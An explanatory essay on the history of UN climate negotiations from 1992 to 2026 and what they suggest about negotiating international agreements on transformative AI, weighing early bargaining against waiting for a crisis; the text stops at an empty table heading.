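# Climate negotiations as a precedent for international agreement on transformative AI

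## Three decades of climate treaties, 1992 to 2026

Since the early 1990s, governments have tried to agree on limits to greenhouse gas emissions through United Nations climate negotiations. People who think about how states might govern artificial intelligence sometimes treat these talks as a precedent because the two problems seem similar. In both, the danger crosses borders, experts describe it before most voters feel it, and a country that acts alone bears the full burden of prevention but gets only a small share of the benefit.

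In 1992 governments negotiated a treaty meant to prevent dangerous human interference with the climate. Nearly every state eventually joined it, but it set no binding limit on any state's emissions. Binding limits came five years later, for industrialised countries only, and the United States, then the largest emitter, never accepted them. Since the Paris Agreement of 2015 each state has chosen its own target. In November 2026 the yearly conference ended without agreement on its main text. In this pattern, which can be called delayed commitment, states acknowledge a threat long before they accept costly, specific duties to reduce it.

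Transformative AI means AI that would change the economy, security and politics at least as much as an industrial revolution. A government that slowed its development for safety's sake would immediately lose economic growth and perhaps military advantage, while the worst harms it was trying to prevent might be years away and fall largely on other people. Much therefore depends on salience, which is how much an issue matters to voters and leaders relative to other issues. A well-known issue that nearly everyone considers serious can still have low salience, because prices, jobs or a war come first when a cabinet decides how to use its money and political capital.

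### Why the harm comes late

Carbon dioxide, the main greenhouse gas that people emit, piles up. Oceans and forests take in roughly half of each year's emissions and the rest stays in the air, much of it for centuries. Warming follows the size of the pile, so what matters is the total that people have ever emitted and not the amount they emit in a given year. The relation is close to a straight line:

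warming in °C ≈ 0.45 × total CO2 emitted, in trillions of tonnes

Each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the world by about 0.45°C, according to the central estimate in the 2021 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science for governments. People emit about 40 billion tonnes (0.04 trillion) a year, which adds a little under 0.02°C. If a country responsible for one per cent of those emissions stopped emitting entirely for a year, it would wreck its economy, and the world would end up about 0.0002°C cooler than otherwise.

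The timing of the costs and benefits is as awkward as the size. Most of the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide arrives within a decade or two and then lingers, so the benefit of not emitting it is spread thinly over everyone alive and many people not yet born. The effect of even a steep worldwide cut would take around twenty years to stand out clearly from natural swings in global temperature. But the cost of closing a coal plant comes in the year it closes, and the local member of parliament knows who bears it.

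### What governments agreed in 1992

Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, before treaty talks began. Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* quotes Jean-Pascal van Ypersele, a former vice-chair of the panel, who credits an understanding between Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher with making that possible. The panel published its first report in 1990, and the UN General Assembly opened treaty talks that December. Seventeen months later, in May 1992, negotiators adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in New York. Presidents and prime ministers signed it at the Rio Earth Summit in June, and it came into force in 1994.

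A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims and institutions and leaves specific duties to later agreements. The aim of the climate convention (United Nations, 1992) is to stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". The negotiators put no number on "dangerous", and they acknowledged in the preamble that there were many uncertainties over the timing, size and regional pattern of climate change. Under Article 3, governments should not use a lack of full certainty as a reason to postpone precautions against serious or irreversible damage, though these precautions should be cost-effective.

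The convention uses the mandatory "shall" for some duties that apply to all parties. They must keep inventories of their emissions, draw up national programmes to limit climate change and adapt to it, cooperate on technology and research, and report on all this to the Conference of the Parties (COP), the yearly meeting that governs the convention. None of these duties limits how much a state may emit.

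The industrialised countries, listed in the convention's Annex I, accepted more obligations than other states. They had produced most past emissions and were to act first, on the principle that states have "common but differentiated responsibilities". The richest, named in a further list, also promised to pay the full cost of developing countries' reporting and an agreed share of the cost of their other measures. Negotiators agreed that how far poorer states met their commitments would depend on that money, and acknowledged that development and ending poverty were those states' "first and overriding priorities".

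The treaty's emissions provisions avoid setting a binding target. Article 4.2(a) obliges each Annex I country to adopt policies that limit its emissions, and recognizes that returning to "earlier levels" by the end of the decade would help. Article 4.2(b) obliges the same countries to report on those policies "with the aim of returning" to their 1990 levels. The deadline and the baseline are therefore in separate subparagraphs, and the only firm obligations are to have policies and to report on them. Everyone read the two provisions together as a target of 1990 levels by 2000, but no country would have broken the treaty by missing it. The United States insisted on this, according to Just Security's January 2026 analysis, *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*.

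The aim would not have been enough even if every country on the list had met it. The objective concerns concentrations of greenhouse gases, which keep rising if emissions are held at their 1990 level. The negotiators seem to have understood that the aim was a beginning, because they included a process for tightening it. The first COP had to review whether the Annex I provisions were adequate, a second review was due by the end of 1998, and more were to follow at regular intervals until the parties met the objective. The negotiators made no similar provision for moving countries onto the list against their will, because a change to Annex I needed the approval of the country concerned.

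The treaty was uncontroversial in the United States, which was the first industrialised country to ratify it. Just Security describes a voice vote in the Senate in 1992 and Carbon Brief a count of 92 to 0, but both report that nobody voted against it. President George H. W. Bush called the convention a "first step", an accurate description that was easy to give because the treaty required so little.

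### Berlin, the Senate and Kyoto

The review clause worked at first. When the parties met in Berlin from 28 March to 7 April 1995, they judged the 1992 provisions inadequate and agreed to negotiate stronger ones. Under this Berlin Mandate, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that follows UN environmental talks, Annex I countries would negotiate numerical emission limits and reductions for dates such as 2005, 2010 and 2020. Countries outside Annex I would take on no new commitments in the process.

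The American position hardened in both directions over the next two years. In July 1996 a State Department official called for "legally binding" targets for Annex I countries, reversing the stance of 1992. The Senate went the other way. In July 1997, five months before the deal was due in Kyoto, it took up the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), usually known as the Byrd-Hagel resolution after the Democrat Robert Byrd and the Republican Chuck Hagel. More than sixty senators from both parties sponsored it. They set two conditions, and held that the United States should not sign an agreement that failed either:

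- If the agreement contained new commitments for Annex I countries, it must also contain new, specific, scheduled commitments for developing countries within the same compliance period.
- The agreement must not cause serious harm to the American economy.

The senators called the Berlin Mandate's exemption of 129 countries, including China, Mexico, India, Brazil and South Korea, "environmentally flawed". They expected developing countries' emissions to overtake those of rich countries as early as 2015. They also feared lost jobs and higher energy prices. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) records a vote of 95 to 0, with five senators not voting.

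The resolution expressed the "sense of the Senate" and was not legally binding, but it was close to decisive politically because ratifying a treaty takes two-thirds of the senators present. It also contradicted the Berlin Mandate. In 1995 American diplomats had agreed to a negotiation that could not produce commitments for developing countries, and in 1997 the Senate, whose consent they needed, declared that it would accept no treaty without them. It is less clear whether commitments from China and India would have won the Senate over, because the condition about economic harm was loose enough for opponents to invoke against almost any treaty.

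The parties adopted the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997. It set binding emissions targets for 37 industrialised countries and the European Community, averaging five per cent below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012, according to the UNFCCC's *Text of the Kyoto Protocol* (UNFCCC refers to both the 1992 convention and its secretariat). Developing countries took on no targets. President Bill Clinton signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and his successor, George W. Bush, rejected it in 2001.

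The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after 55 states had ratified it, including industrialised countries that together accounted for 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States, which accounted for more than a third of those emissions, would not ratify, so the threshold could not be met without Russia. Russia ratified late in 2004, and the protocol came into force in February 2005. No country was under a binding limit until 2008, sixteen years after governments had agreed that the danger existed. Fewer countries took part in a second round of targets, which ran to 2020.

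### From Copenhagen to Paris

By then negotiators fought mainly about the division between countries with targets and countries without them. At a meeting in Bali in 2007, they gave themselves two years to settle what would come after 2012, with the Copenhagen conference of December 2009 as the deadline. Well over a hundred heads of state and government attended Copenhagen, and judged by the seniority of those attending, climate had never been a more prominent issue.

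The result was a short, non-binding political text. According to C2ES's *15th Session of the Conference of the Parties*, an account by an American environmental non-profit, a handful of leaders settled its terms among themselves on the final day, and it took most of another day to find a procedure that would get the text past the governments that bitterly objected. The decision attached to the UNFCCC's *Copenhagen Accord* (2009) therefore "takes note of" the leaders' deal rather than adopting it. The deal set an aspirational goal of holding warming to 2°C and invited countries to submit their own pledges by 31 January 2010.

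Copenhagen failed to produce a successor to Kyoto, and many observers wrote it off. But the parties kept its method, and at Cancún in 2010 they formally adopted a non-binding instrument that built on the Copenhagen accord. It strengthened reporting and review and covered developed and developing countries alike. It also quantified the danger that the 1992 treaty had left undefined eighteen years earlier.

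The Paris Agreement of December 2015 put the method into a treaty. Its goal is to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels while pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Each party writes its own climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and every five years replaces it with one that should be more ambitious. This arrangement is called pledge and review because states set their own targets and the parties periodically review them together. The binding obligations are procedural. A party must submit a plan, keep updating it and report on its progress, but missing its target is not a breach.

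Paris thus gained wider participation by giving up binding limits. Kyoto set such limits for about forty parties, which did not include China or the United States, the two largest emitters of the following decade. Paris has almost two hundred parties, and each chooses its own limits. A binding target has no force in a country that declines to take it on, so Paris is not simply weaker than Kyoto. Still, the treaties went from a voluntary aim in 1992 to binding targets in 1997 and back to voluntary targets in 2015, which counts against the expectation that voluntary aims lead to binding duties.

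American constitutional law did much to shape this. Michael Gerrard, a climate lawyer at Columbia University, told Carbon Brief that Barack Obama's government treated Paris as imposing no binding legal obligations on the United States, so that the president could join without asking the Senate. A Paris Agreement with binding targets would have gone to the Senate, which had voted 95 to 0 in 1997.

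### The United States in and out

A US president acting alone can withdraw from an agreement that an earlier president joined alone. The table gives the American record on the three agreements, with dates from Carbon Brief, the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program and two United Nations notices, *C.N.71.2025.TREATIES-XXVII.7.d (Depositary Notification)* (2025) and *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026).

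| Agreement | Entry | Exit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1992 convention | Ratified in 1992 | Notice on 27 February 2026, effective 27 February 2027 |
| Kyoto Protocol | Signed in 1998, never ratified | Rejected in 2001 |
| Paris Agreement, first membership | Approved in 2016 | Notice in November 2019, effective November 2020 |
| Paris Agreement, second membership | Rejoined on 19 February 2021 | Notice on 27 January 2025, effective 27 January 2026 |

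The United States had left the Paris Agreement once before, but this is its first withdrawal from the 1992 convention. In a memorandum of 7 January 2026, President Donald Trump directed the country to withdraw from the convention and 65 other international bodies, including the IPCC. The memorandum defined withdrawal from UN entities as ceasing to take part in them or fund them, so for some weeks it was unclear whether he meant a legal withdrawal. The notice of 27 February confirmed that he did. Withdrawal takes effect a year after notice, so in December 2026 the United States is still formally a party to the convention, though no longer to Paris. Nevitt and Patel (2026) point out in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* that no other state has ever moved to leave the convention.

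Senate approval protected the convention only for a while. Trump's first administration left the Paris Agreement but stayed in the convention, and his second is leaving both. Lawyers mostly accept that a president may do this, although the Supreme Court has never decided the point. They disagree more about how the United States could rejoin. Nevitt and Patel argue that the Senate's 1992 consent still stands, and that a new president could bring the country back into both agreements within 120 days of taking office in 2029. Joanna Depledge, a Cambridge historian of the negotiations interviewed by Carbon Brief, thinks that rejoining needs a new Senate vote, and so there is "no way back now".

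Experts also disagree about how much the departure matters. The United States had in practice already left during 2025, when it stayed away from the talks, stopped paying its contribution (normally about 22 per cent of the secretariat's core budget) and failed to file its compulsory emissions report. Depledge expects the system to hold, but says the same exit ten years earlier would have seriously threatened it. Sue Biniaz, a former American climate negotiator and one of the legal architects of Paris, worries more about the talks themselves, where the United States had often brokered deals between other parties. A government outside a treaty can still obstruct the countries inside it. In 2025 the Trump administration threatened tariffs and visa restrictions against states and negotiators that backed a plan to cut emissions from shipping, and the International Maritime Organization postponed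 the plan.

Simon Stiell, who heads the convention's secretariat and could be expected to defend the process, called the withdrawal "a colossal own goal" in UN Climate Change's *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026). He also cited a declaration by 194 countries that the Paris Agreement is working. UN scientists were gloomier in October 2026. They projected that the world would warm by a further 1.2°C even if every country kept its promises, according to Naharnet's *US is a big reason for world losing ground* (2026).

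### Antalya, November 2026

The thirty-first conference, COP31, met in Antalya, Turkey, under a joint Turkish and Australian presidency and was the longest in the history of the talks. The presidency had drafted an overall political agreement, the "Antalya pact". Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the European Union, the United Kingdom and several of the countries most vulnerable to climate change rejected the pact in the final hours because it lacked clear language on cutting fossil fuels or on increasing money for poorer countries.

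At Antalya, the more ambitious governments blocked a text that had already been watered down. The parties decide by consensus, or something near it, which is usually criticized for letting the most reluctant government weaken the text. In *No Antalya Pact, but Some Signs of Progress Emerge from COP31* (Paul 2026), Patricia Zurita of Conservation International, an environmental group, defended the choice. She argued that a weak agreement would have been worse than none, even though the world could not afford the delay. John Verdieck of the Nature Conservancy, another environmental group, feared that the failure could undo the explicit reference to fossil fuels that earlier conferences had needed almost thirty years to reach. The 1992 convention does mention fossil fuels, but as the livelihood of exporting countries that deserve special consideration. Governments did not jointly call for a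 transition away from them until the Dubai conference in 2023.

Delegates did adopt many lesser items in the closing session, most of them limited or procedural. They extended by three years a work programme on helping workers and regions that depend on fossil fuels, but postponed to COP32 the harder questions about a new body for the same purpose, such as who would fund it. Governments had earlier committed to tripling the money for adaptation by 2035, but at Antalya they could not agree on the baseline for the tripling and left a proposed target of $120 billion undecided.

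Outside the formal talks, around 80 countries signed a pledge to raise electricity's share of the world's final energy use from just over 20 per cent to 35 per cent by 2035. The pledge is voluntary and did not require consensus. Paul takes it as a sign that practical work now runs alongside the UN process instead of waiting for it. That may be right, but the pledge is only a few weeks old and does not yet show what governments will build.

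People draw different lessons for transformative AI from this history. Some conclude that governments should start negotiating over AI as early as they can, because they take so long to move from admitting a danger to accepting duties. Others conclude that negotiating before governments care much produces weak terms that are hard to change later, so serious negotiation should wait until the issue is prominent. Still others think that climate is a poor match for AI and that negotiators should learn from other agreements.

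## The case for bargaining over AI early

Governments needed twenty-one yearly climate conferences to reach the Paris Agreement, and its central promises are not binding. In *After Paris*, Perlo (2025), a policy analyst at the French Center for AI Security, takes this as a warning about AI. He wrote days after an AI summit in Paris ended with a declaration that the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. He argues that AI develops faster than treaties do, so the next summit should at least open serious talks on binding, enforceable agreements. Governments would then have a draft ready if severe risks became concrete.

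Perlo expects the objection that experts disagree too much about AI for governments to act on what they say. He answers with the Berlin conference of 1995, where governments judged their climate commitments inadequate and agreed to negotiate stronger ones. By his dating, this was about six years before there was an extremely strong scientific consensus that people were causing the warming. The example is good evidence that governments can act while scientists still disagree, but weaker evidence that acting early works, because Berlin led to Kyoto, and the US Senate had rejected Kyoto's terms before negotiators wrote them. Perlo blames the negotiators for being too optimistic about what American politicians would ratify.

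### What ten years of waiting cost

Every year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares the emissions cuts that countries have promised with the cuts needed to meet the agreed temperature limits. In *10 things to know about the Emissions Gap 2019* (2019), UNEP showed how delay increases the cuts required. Staying on course for 1.5°C meant cutting emissions by 7.6 per cent a year from 2020. If the world had started ten years earlier, 3.3 per cent a year would have been enough, and if it waited until 2025, it would need to cut emissions by 15.5 per cent a year.

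These rates come from a short calculation:

yearly cut = 1 − (target ÷ starting emissions)^(1 ÷ years left)

The target for 2030 is roughly 25 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases. Emissions were 55.3 billion tonnes in 2018 and had been growing by 1.5 per cent a year, according to Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site. At that rate, emissions in 2010 would have been about 49 billion tonnes.

| Cuts begin in | Emissions at the start (billion tonnes) | Years left to 2030 | Cut needed each year |
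| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | about 49 | 20 | 3.3% |
| 2020 | about 55 | 10 | 7.6% |
| 2025 | about 58 | 5 | 15.5% |

Most of the jump between the first two rows comes from having ten years to cut emissions instead of twenty, and little of it from growth in emissions. If emissions had stayed at 49 billion tonnes throughout the 2010s, the rate needed from 2020 would still have been about 6.5 per cent. For comparison, carbon dioxide emissions fell by roughly 5 per cent in 2020, when the pandemic shut down much of the world economy, and rose again the year after. The rate needed to meet the easier limit of 2°C also rose, from 0.7 per cent a year starting in 2010 to 2.7 per cent a year starting in 2020, according to Dialogue Earth.

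In its 2026 report, the agency calls for cuts of 18 per cent by 2030 and 45 per cent by 2035, both from 2025 levels. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) compares these with countries' pledges, which would cut emissions by 5 to 8 per cent by 2030 and 11 to 15 per cent by 2035 if every government met them. The required cuts average 5.7 per cent a year, down from 7.6 per cent because the goal is now looser. The new pathway lets warming peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and gives about an even chance of bringing it back to 1.5°C by 2100.

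Bringing temperatures back down would mean removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air and storing it permanently, according to the executive summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). That is about eight years of global carbon dioxide emissions at the present rate, and the UN agency is not sure that it can be done. The pathway also leaves the steepest cuts until later. Its central figures imply cuts of about 4 per cent a year up to 2030 and nearly 8 per cent a year over the following five years.

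Waiting made it more expensive to hold warming to 1.5°C, and the agency now says the chance to do so with little or no overshoot has gone. Waiting also had some benefit, since solar and wind power have spread faster than even optimistic forecasters expected, and avoiding a tonne of emissions often costs less than it did in 2010. But solar panels became cheap partly because a few governments subsidised them while they were still expensive.

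A larger difficulty in applying these numbers to diplomacy is that they measure the cost of cutting emissions late, not of negotiating late. Governments agreed to a treaty in 1992, with a yearly conference and a review clause, and still put off most of the cuts. Supporters of early talks can reply that without the treaty there would have been no emissions inventories, Kyoto Protocol or Paris targets, and that emissions would now be even higher. That may well be true, though nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Opponents can reply that terms agreed before governments care tend to be weak and stay weak.

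### What accumulates while governments wait

Delay makes climate targets harder to meet because carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere. Applying the same argument to AI requires identifying what accumulates as AI negotiations are delayed.

Investment could make a later agreement harder. A company that has borrowed to build a data centre needs to run it, and its lenders, suppliers and local workers all stand to lose if a treaty slows it down. Dependence could have the same effect, because a pause that would inconvenience a few researchers today could disrupt hospitals, banks and armies once they rely on the systems. A state that is ahead also gives up more by stopping. Perlo writes that failing to act now will make later action harder, but he offers no evidence from AI. The claim is plausible, and it fits how owners of coal plants have behaved. Still, some things could get easier with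 time, such as testing models or persuading voters that the danger is real. Nobody can yet calculate a yearly rate for AI, as the UN agency did for emissions, because governments have not agreed on a limit to calculate from.

The growing stock of computer chips may be a clearer reason to bargain early. Most proposals for an AI treaty would regulate models by the amount of computation used to train them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews these proposals and possible ways to check compliance. One is to build identifiers into chips and list them in an international registry, so that inspectors know where they are. Governments might have to retrofit or phase out chips already in use, so each year of untracked sales adds to the hardware that inspectors would have to find under a later treaty.

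Better algorithms add to the problem because they reduce the computation needed for a given ability. Suppose, for illustration, that the requirement halves every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would then take about 3 × 10^24 in five years, and inspectors would have to watch facilities about a thirtieth of the size. The requirement falls whether or not governments have signed a treaty, but a treaty already in force would at least have inspectors and ownership records. The comparison with carbon dioxide is limited, since a chip is out of date within several years and the gas lasts for centuries.

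### What AI diplomacy has built since 2023

Even if delay did not make an agreement harder to reach, governments would need people and procedures to carry one out. Inspectors need training, and states need to trust one another's test results. Supporters of early bargaining want this work to start before an emergency. Much of it has started, though almost none of it is binding.

The most visible part is a series of summits that the British government began at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

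| Summit | Support for the closing text | What it added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union | A shared statement that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, and a plan for an expert report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the European Union | Work on common risk thresholds, and voluntary company pledges |
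| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the United States or the United Kingdom | A broader agenda that included energy use and access to AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | A voluntary declaration, largely about spreading AI's benefits |

The number of countries signing the summit declaration has tripled since Bletchley, while the focus has shifted from catastrophic risk towards access and development. Perlo found the discussion in Paris distinctly hostile to regulation. A text that both the United States and China will sign has some value, but after four summits no government has accepted a limit on what its companies may build.

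The summits have produced more expertise than rules. The expert report planned at Bletchley became the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Ninety-six specialists worked on the first edition, published in January 2025, and a second followed in February 2026. Several governments also set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test models. Scholefield and colleagues count them in the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, and note that the British and American institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. China has no single official institute, but five Chinese organisations together do similar work. Such institutes can also change direction with the government that funds them. During 2025, both the British and American institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names.

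In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, United Nations member states agreed to create an independent scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly established both in August 2025. The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years and are to write a yearly report that informs policy without prescribing it. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026, over American opposition. The Dialogue is open to every member state, along with companies, researchers and campaign groups, and the Assembly scheduled its first two sessions for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Its co-chairs summarise the discussion, but it does not negotiate commitments. Neither body covers military uses of AI, which worry rival powers most.

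The UN's AI panel resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which governments set up two years before they began to negotiate a treaty. The UN took about seventeen months to go from promising the AI panel to appointing its members, as long as climate negotiators took to write the entire 1992 convention. This supports the view that AI institutions take time to build and that governments should not wait for a crisis to build them. But it also suggests that a lack of institutions did not hold climate policy back. Governments had a climate panel, a secretariat and a yearly conference by 1995, and they spent the following decades arguing about who should cut emissions and who should pay.

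### A treaty that depends on test results

Scholefield and colleagues, two of whom work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on threats to human survival, propose a way around part of that argument. Under their "conditional AI safety treaty", governments would agree on a test and on what to do if a model failed it, without first having to agree on how dangerous AI is.

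The treaty would work roughly as follows:

1. Safety institutes set a threshold of training computation and revise it as algorithms improve.
2. Developers of models above the threshold let the institutes test them at intervals during development, with access to the models' internal workings as well as their answers.
3. Accredited private auditors check the developers' security, risk management and safety culture.
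4. If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the government concerned must make sure that its development pauses.

To catch anyone who trains a large model in secret, governments would require cloud companies to identify their customers and report how much computation each uses. They would also track chip sales through customs and financial records, look for data centres by satellite, and inspect sites in person. The treaty would have to include the United States and China to be effective, and ideally it would cover military models too.

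The important difference between the conditional treaty and the 1992 convention is that the treaty's consequence, a pause, is automatic. Climate negotiators left "dangerous" undefined and promised to review their commitments, so each tightening required a new negotiation, and any large state could refuse the result. Under the conditional treaty, a state accepts the duty to pause before it knows whether that duty will ever apply. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, whose work Scholefield and colleagues also review, suggest a milder remedy for the same weakness, in which a framework convention on AI would list its future protocols at the start, with dates for negotiating them.

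The weak point of such a treaty is the test that decides whether a company must stop. The UK institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, and small changes in how testers phrase a question can change a model's score considerably. Scholefield and colleagues leave the threshold to the institutes, and the proposals they reviewed differ on it by a factor of 10,000, from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. Chinese officials would also be relying on an American institute to decide whether an American company had to stop, and American officials would be relying on a Chinese institute to do the same for Chinese companies. Officials would still argue over how much danger justifies a sacrifice each time a test result came in, but the treaty would already specify what followed from the result.

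The proposal's supporters accept that the public and policymakers may have to see AI's risks differently before governments will sign, and that people may respond only to concrete harm. So they want companies to report harmful incidents now, and they think governments could introduce audits and customer checks in their own countries without waiting for a treaty.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

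Another argument for starting early, separate from how long treaties take, is that uncertainty makes mutual insurance possible. Two people can insure each other against fire only while neither knows whose house will burn. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies this reasoning to great powers. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly whatever people can. The worry is that one state might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that it could take nearly all future resources for itself.

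In Forethought's example the United States and China each control 10 units of resources, and each has an even chance of winning the race. The winner would end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. Alternatively they could agree now to take 5,000 each. Forethought assumes that both are cautious in a particular way, so that going from 10 units to 100 matters as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Under that assumption, a power with probability *p* of winning values the race as highly as a guaranteed

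10,000^*p* units

With an even chance of winning, the race is worth 100 units to each side. An equal split guarantees each 5,000, so both should much prefer the deal. If one side's chance rises to 90 per cent, the race is worth about 4,000 units to it, which is still less than an equal split. At 95 per cent the race is worth about 6,300, and that side will refuse an equal split. Some bargain remains possible because the weaker side would accept almost anything, but the terms it can get worsen as the odds become clearer.

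The result depends heavily on how cautious the two powers are. If they cared only about the average outcome, the race would be worth 5,000 units to each and neither would gain from a deal. A deal is also harder to reach if each side privately believes it will probably win. With the degree of caution Forethought assumes, they can still find a split that suits both unless each puts its own chances above about 92 per cent. With milder caution (valuing resources by their square root), that threshold falls to about 70 per cent, and two governments could plausibly be that confident.

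An early bargain might also not hold. A state that later became sure of winning would have strong reason to break it, and sanctions would hardly deter a state about to dominate everyone else. Forethought suggests that the two powers could grow at the same pace and monitor each other, with checks like those the United States and the Soviet Union accepted under nuclear arms treaties, or sign for a limited period and renegotiate. It also considers AI systems built to enforce the terms even against the state that built them. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, though more hopeful than not, and it worries that governments could make enormous commitments before they understood them.

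The climate negotiations don't directly support the argument for bargaining early, because in 1992 the main parties already had a good idea of their interests. Oil exporters, the United States and the poorer countries knew roughly what deep cuts would cost them, and each got wording into the convention that protected them. Supporters of early bargaining can reasonably infer that this is why the convention was so weak, and that AI gives governments a chance they never had with climate. But that inference depends on AI being different from climate, so the climate record cannot confirm it.

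It also requires governments to be uncertain about their own prospects in AI, and most are not. Perlo thinks it unlikely that India, Russia or Brazil will ever dominate AI, and countries in that position have good reason to want limits but little to trade for them. The uncertainty that matters is over whether the United States or China will lead, and it may not last. At the Paris summit in 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said that the United States was the leader in AI and that his government planned to keep it that way. Politicians say such things whether or not they believe them, but a government that did believe it would ask for much more than half.

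## The case for waiting until governments care

Negotiating early is worthwhile only if the terms last until governments need them, and there is good reason to doubt that they would. While an issue is marginal, ministers leave it to officials, who can agree fairly easily because little depends on the result. When the issue starts to matter, ministers take over, and they have no particular reason to respect a bargain that other people made for other purposes.

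Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie think tank, makes this argument about AI in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* (2025). He says that most proposals for AI treaties treat the problem as one of coordination, assuming that states want roughly compatible things and that a clever enough design would let them have them. He thinks better design cannot help, because the states that matter do not want a treaty at all.

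### Why the main powers hold back

An agreement without the United States would achieve little, because most of the leading developers are there and it controls much of the supply of chips. But the United States can regulate its own companies whenever it likes, and it has no domestic standard that it wants other countries to copy. The things it wants from them, such as military bases or intelligence, have nothing to do with regulating AI. A verifiable treaty would also require the United States and China to let outsiders examine models and training runs that they increasingly guard as strategic assets. Middle powers such as Britain and France have little leverage. They know less about AI than the two governments they would like to restrain, and either government might see a proposal from them as an attempt to catch up.

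The part of this argument about the United States seems the weakest. A government that worried only about what its companies sold at home could manage alone, but one that worried about engineered pathogens would need China to act too, and so would have something to ask of China. Leicht could reply that Washington does not yet worry enough to make concessions in exchange for Chinese restraint.

That reply leads to his second obstacle, which is that governments disagree about how much AI matters. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued rules that sorted the world's countries into three tiers, with unlimited access to the best American chips for the top tier only. India landed in the second tier, and the line between tiers ran through the middle of the European Union. Leicht argues that governments that understood what was at stake would have fought over their placing with threats,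 concessions and meetings between leaders, and he takes their passivity as evidence that foreign ministries barely knew what was happening in AI. The rules did not last either. The Trump administration declined to enforce them and moved to rescind them, as the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) recounts in *Architecture Without an Architect?*

Leicht's third obstacle would remain even if every government held the same view today. Treaties take years to negotiate, and governments would keep changing their minds about what AI is in the meantime. Talks that began with deepfakes and copyright might end up being about weapons, which different ministries handle. Trying to choose the right negotiators at the start would not help much, because nobody knows whether jobs or security will become urgent first.

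### What happened to the EU AI Act

Leicht's main example is the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, when few voters had any opinion about AI. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, before the law was finished, and Leicht describes three effects of the attention that followed.

First, officials who had been writing rules for a consumer market were now dealing with economic strategy and, to some extent, security. Compromises that had made sense as market regulation were worth little when governments judged them as industrial policy. AI also became important enough to affect elections, if only slightly. For both reasons, the decisions moved up from technical advisers to ministers and heads of government, who had little trust in a deal made by people with different priorities.

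The Act nearly failed. According to the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), France and Germany were worried about competitiveness and successfully lobbied to weaken its requirements for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT. Bayer (2025) observed in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* that by July 2025 the Act seemed to be losing support even among EU officials.

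But the EU AI Act did become binding law in 2024. It is better evidence that governments reopen early bargains than that those bargains come to nothing. The existing draft may even have helped, because the EU could amend it when ChatGPT arrived, while most other governments had to start from scratch. However, treaty negotiators can't outvote a reluctant government as the EU can, so a government that changed its mind halfway through talks on an AI treaty could leave.

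The AI summits changed in much the same way, though they did not end in a law. Leicht says the British lost control of the summits once other countries began to care and stopped going along with Britain's focus on safety. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that participants in Paris had to present their work on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. That summer the G7, a club of rich democracies, issued a statement on AI that did not contain the word "safety", as Kraus (2025) noted in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*.

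### Agreements that followed crises

Leicht concludes that international rules on AI will be narrow and reactive. Governments will act when an event suddenly aligns their interests, and only on the problem it exposed. He compares this with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The naval arms race had continued for years after the First World War and stopped when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. He also cites the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one risk from one country and which China and Russia supported. The deal worked until the United States left it in 2018.

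For AI, he imagines leaders meeting at the last minute after a cyberattack or an engineered pathogen, with hastily assembled advisers. So he wants people to write proposals now and have them ready. The proposals should be short and divided into separable parts, so that exhausted leaders can adopt one part without accepting the rest, and should use language that labour or security officials already use. He also wants experts to brief governments that often mediate, such as Switzerland and Qatar, before their mediation is needed.

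Wilkinson and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from past crises. They argue that rapid progress on governing AI may become possible only when the harm from inaction is too great to ignore, and that foresight alone has rarely produced durable international rules.

| Crisis | What governments did afterwards | What existed beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- |
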